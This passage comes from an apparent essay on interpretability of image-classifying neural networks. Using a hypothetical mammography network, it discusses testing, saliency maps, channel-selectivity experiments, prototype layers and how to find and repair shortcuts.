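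Testing can establish a lot about a network's accuracy. If a network classifies 3,000 films without a mistake, we can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 0.1%, because a network that was wrong on one film in 1,000 would classify all 3,000 correctly only about 5% of the time. This reasoning assumes that future films come from the same source as the tested ones, and it can mislead if the test films are too easy. Rudin and colleagues mention an example from fertility medicine in which many obvious cases in the sample inflated a model's reported performance.

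Lago and colleagues trained their test model, a convolutional network, to find lesions on synthetic mammograms of mostly fatty breasts. It perfectly separated mammograms with and without lesions for that kind of breast, but its performance fell as the tissue became denser.

Reading the filters could help someone predict this kind of failure. Dense tissue looks bright on an X-ray, as lesions do. Suppose a channel subtracts the brightness around a spot from the brightness of the spot, then adds a bias of −30. For a lesion with a brightness of 200, the channel gives 200 − 100 − 30 = 70 when the surrounding tissue has a brightness of 100. In dense tissue with a brightness of 180, it gives 200 − 180 − 30 = −10, which the ReLU turns into 0. Anyone who knew how this channel worked would know to test the network on dense breasts.

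A defender of the instrument view could reply that any radiologist would have suggested that test anyway. A radiologist would also suggest testing the network on new X-ray equipment, which Rudin warns can substantially reduce accuracy. A hospital can retest the network whenever it buys a machine, much as it would recalibrate a measuring device. It's harder to test for differences that nobody has thought of, such as the compression artefacts in Hoffmann and colleagues' bird photographs.

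The comparison with eyesight also fails here. An eye chart has only letters on it, but we trust the result for X-rays because we know from long experience how human vision succeeds and fails. We have no such experience with an encoder. If it uses non-robust features, it can represent two films very differently even when they look identical to us, so we can't tell by looking whether a new film is similar, for the network, to the ones we tested. A radiologist can also say that a film looks odd, while most of the classifiers in the previous sections always give an answer. Elhadri and colleagues note, however, that PIP-Net can abstain when it finds no confident match.

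Post-hoc explanations are also an unreliable warning that a network is failing. Lago and colleagues tested how heat maps from two saliency methods responded when they changed the radiation dose and rotated the films. The maps changed noticeably while the network's accuracy stayed stable, so a hospital that treated a changed heat map as evidence of failure would often have raised a false alarm.

We think the instrument argument works where people know how inputs can differ and can test each difference. It gives the least assurance about unknown differences, which is where a readable encoder would add the most.

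### Do selective channels help a network?

A readable encoder might also be less accurate. Two series of experiments are relevant, although they measured how strongly channels favour particular classes and not how easily people can name them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, calculated a channel's average value for each class and then its class selectivity:

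selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the average for the class that activates the channel most, and μ_rest is the average over all other classes. Three made-up channels in a network with ten classes show how this differs from readability:

| Channel responds to | Average for its top class | Average for the rest | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs only | 6 | 0 | 1.0 |
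| Cats and cars equally | 6 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Dark-to-bright edges in any image | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The polysemantic channel scores 0.8, and the edge detector, which is the easiest of the three to understand completely, scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues deleted channels one at a time by setting their values to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, deleting a highly selective channel did no more damage than deleting an unselective one. On CIFAR-10, more selective channels tended to matter less, with a correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance, and nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. We would expect roughly this pattern if the most important early channels detect edges and textures that many classes share.

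Deletion experiments can be misleading, however. If three channels carry the same essential information, deleting any one of them does little harm. Overall accuracy can also hide large effects on a few cases. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that single channels matter a lot for accuracy on particular classes, more so than random mixtures of channels, but the difference in overall accuracy is small. Suppose one channel in a mammography network detects a rare cancer that appears on 10 films in 1,000. Without that channel, the network might miss every case of that cancer, but its overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point.

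Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided the problems with deletion by changing selectivity during training. They subtracted α times the channels' average selectivity from the usual loss, so a positive α encourages selectivity and a negative α discourages it. Without this term, a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α at −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Accuracy dropped below that level when selectivity fell below about 0.10.

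Two other networks also needed less selectivity than they normally learn. A ResNet-20 lost only about two points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20, and a VGG-16 lost about one point when its selectivity fell by a factor of 10. Raising selectivity did much more harm. Even the smallest positive α significantly reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy, which fell to about 25% at α = 5.

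Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the networks had kept selective features but spread each one over several channels, where the penalty would not detect them. They searched for the weighted sums of channels with the highest selectivity. These sums also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had not just spread the selectivity across channels. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the best sums stayed about equally selective. This makes sense because the next step has to separate the classes.

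Pushing every channel to serve a single class would therefore be a bad way to improve readability. The results don't rule out a gentler way of assigning channels to classes. Farvardin and Chapman's Feature-Align CNN reserves its channels for classes by design and was still fairly accurate. Leavitt and Morcos's penalty may be particularly harmful because it acts on every convolution, including those that should detect shared edges, but this can't be the whole explanation, because they got similar results when they applied it only to the first three or the last three layers.

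The experiments also don't show what would happen if each channel had to stand for a nameable feature, such as a spiky outline or a fine texture. Morcos and colleagues say they did not measure selectivity for features. A network with low class selectivity could have many readable channels for shared parts and textures, or none. Rudin suggests that many datasets can be fit by a lot of different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that some of those models are probably interpretable. Leavitt and Morcos's networks support the first claim, since they reached similar accuracy with very different channels. We don't know whether there is an equally accurate network in which people could name what every channel stands for.

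### What the mammography network's users need to know

The made-up mammography network could serve several purposes, and each needs different answers to the three questions from the first section: what a channel responds to, how its weights produce that response, and how the layers produce the decision.

| Purpose | Questions to answer | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Justify a diagnosis | Response and decision | From the prototype layer to the answer |
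| Find a suspected shortcut | Response and decision | Any one layer where the shortcut is visible |
| Rule out every shortcut | All three | All of them |
| Repair without full retraining | All three | Those that detect the shortcut and pass it on |
| Learn new science | Response and mechanism | From the pixels to the channel with the new pattern |

To justify the diagnosis to a patient, a doctor needs to know that the spiky outline supplied 3.6 of the 5.0 points, and needs evidence that the prototype stands for a spiky outline. Radiologists could provide that evidence by rating the outlines of several hundred masses and comparing their ratings with the similarity scores. If the ratings and scores agree closely on films like the patient's, the doctor can give an honest justification without anyone reading the encoder's weights.

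Named contributions also let the doctor use information that the network doesn't have, which Rudin considers a major advantage of interpretable models. If the patient had surgery at that spot, a scar might explain the spiky outline, and the doctor could subtract the 3.6 points for spikiness, leaving 1.4. But if those 3.6 points also reflect how large or dense the mass is, the doctor will subtract too much.

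Finding a shortcut can be even easier. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that picked up the word "portable" on the film, which indicates the type of equipment. She says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed this, so by her account a post-hoc method could be enough. Rudin and colleagues imagine a mammography network in which one prototype is text, such as a doctor's notes or a patient's ID. A user would recognise the text at once in the prototype layer, and could check whether it affects the network's answers by erasing it from some films.

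It's much harder to show that the network uses no shortcut. A list of sensible prototypes isn't enough, because the vector for a spiky mass can depend on text elsewhere on the film. Erasing the text would reveal this, but only someone who already suspected it would try that. The checkerboard wouldn't appear as a recognisable prototype. Ruling out every such pattern by inspection would require understanding every channel, because any channel left unexamined could carry one. Of the purposes listed, only this one requires the whole network to be readable. The instrument argument is also weakest here, because tests cover only the shortcuts that people have thought of.

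Removing the prototype is the obvious way to fix the text shortcut, but Rudin and colleagues warn that this can leave one class with fewer prototypes than another and so bias the answers. They consider it an open problem to replace a bad prototype without retraining from scratch or harming accuracy. Elhadri and colleagues describe methods in which people remove unwanted prototypes or give feedback for further training, but these methods require each prototype to stand for one thing.

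Removing the prototype also leaves the encoder unchanged, so the remaining prototypes can still respond to the text. The most reliable remedy may be to blank out the text on all the training films and train again, which doesn't require interpreting any convolutions. To repair the existing encoder, someone would have to find the channels that respond to the text and know what else they do. If one of them also responds to tiny specks of calcium, which can be an early sign of cancer, deleting it would remove useful evidence. The results on deleting single channels suggest checking the repaired network separately on each type of lesion, since overall accuracy might hardly change.

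Suppose the network can predict from normal-looking tissue which women will develop cancer several years later. For new science, the unnamed patterns in the encoder are the interesting part. Rudin argues that an interpretable model might also find a hidden pattern that a black box can exploit, provided its designers allow for patterns of the right type. This is difficult when nobody knows the type. Rudin and colleagues give a similar example from materials science, where researchers generally have not yet defined the geometric patterns that determine a material's properties. They hope networks with one pattern per channel could help discover these patterns.

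Researchers would need to know what the predictive channel responds to and exactly how it computes its value, so they could measure the same thing on other films and look for a biological cause. They would have to trace this channel back to the pixels, but could ignore the channels that don't feed into it. They might also find a pattern that no doctor can see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether people would use such features in their own categories if they could recognise them. For the checkerboard, the answer would depend on whether it is a discovery about the structure of the tissue or an artefact of the scanner. Reading the weights would tell researchers what to look for, but they would have to image similar tissue on different machines to find out which it is.
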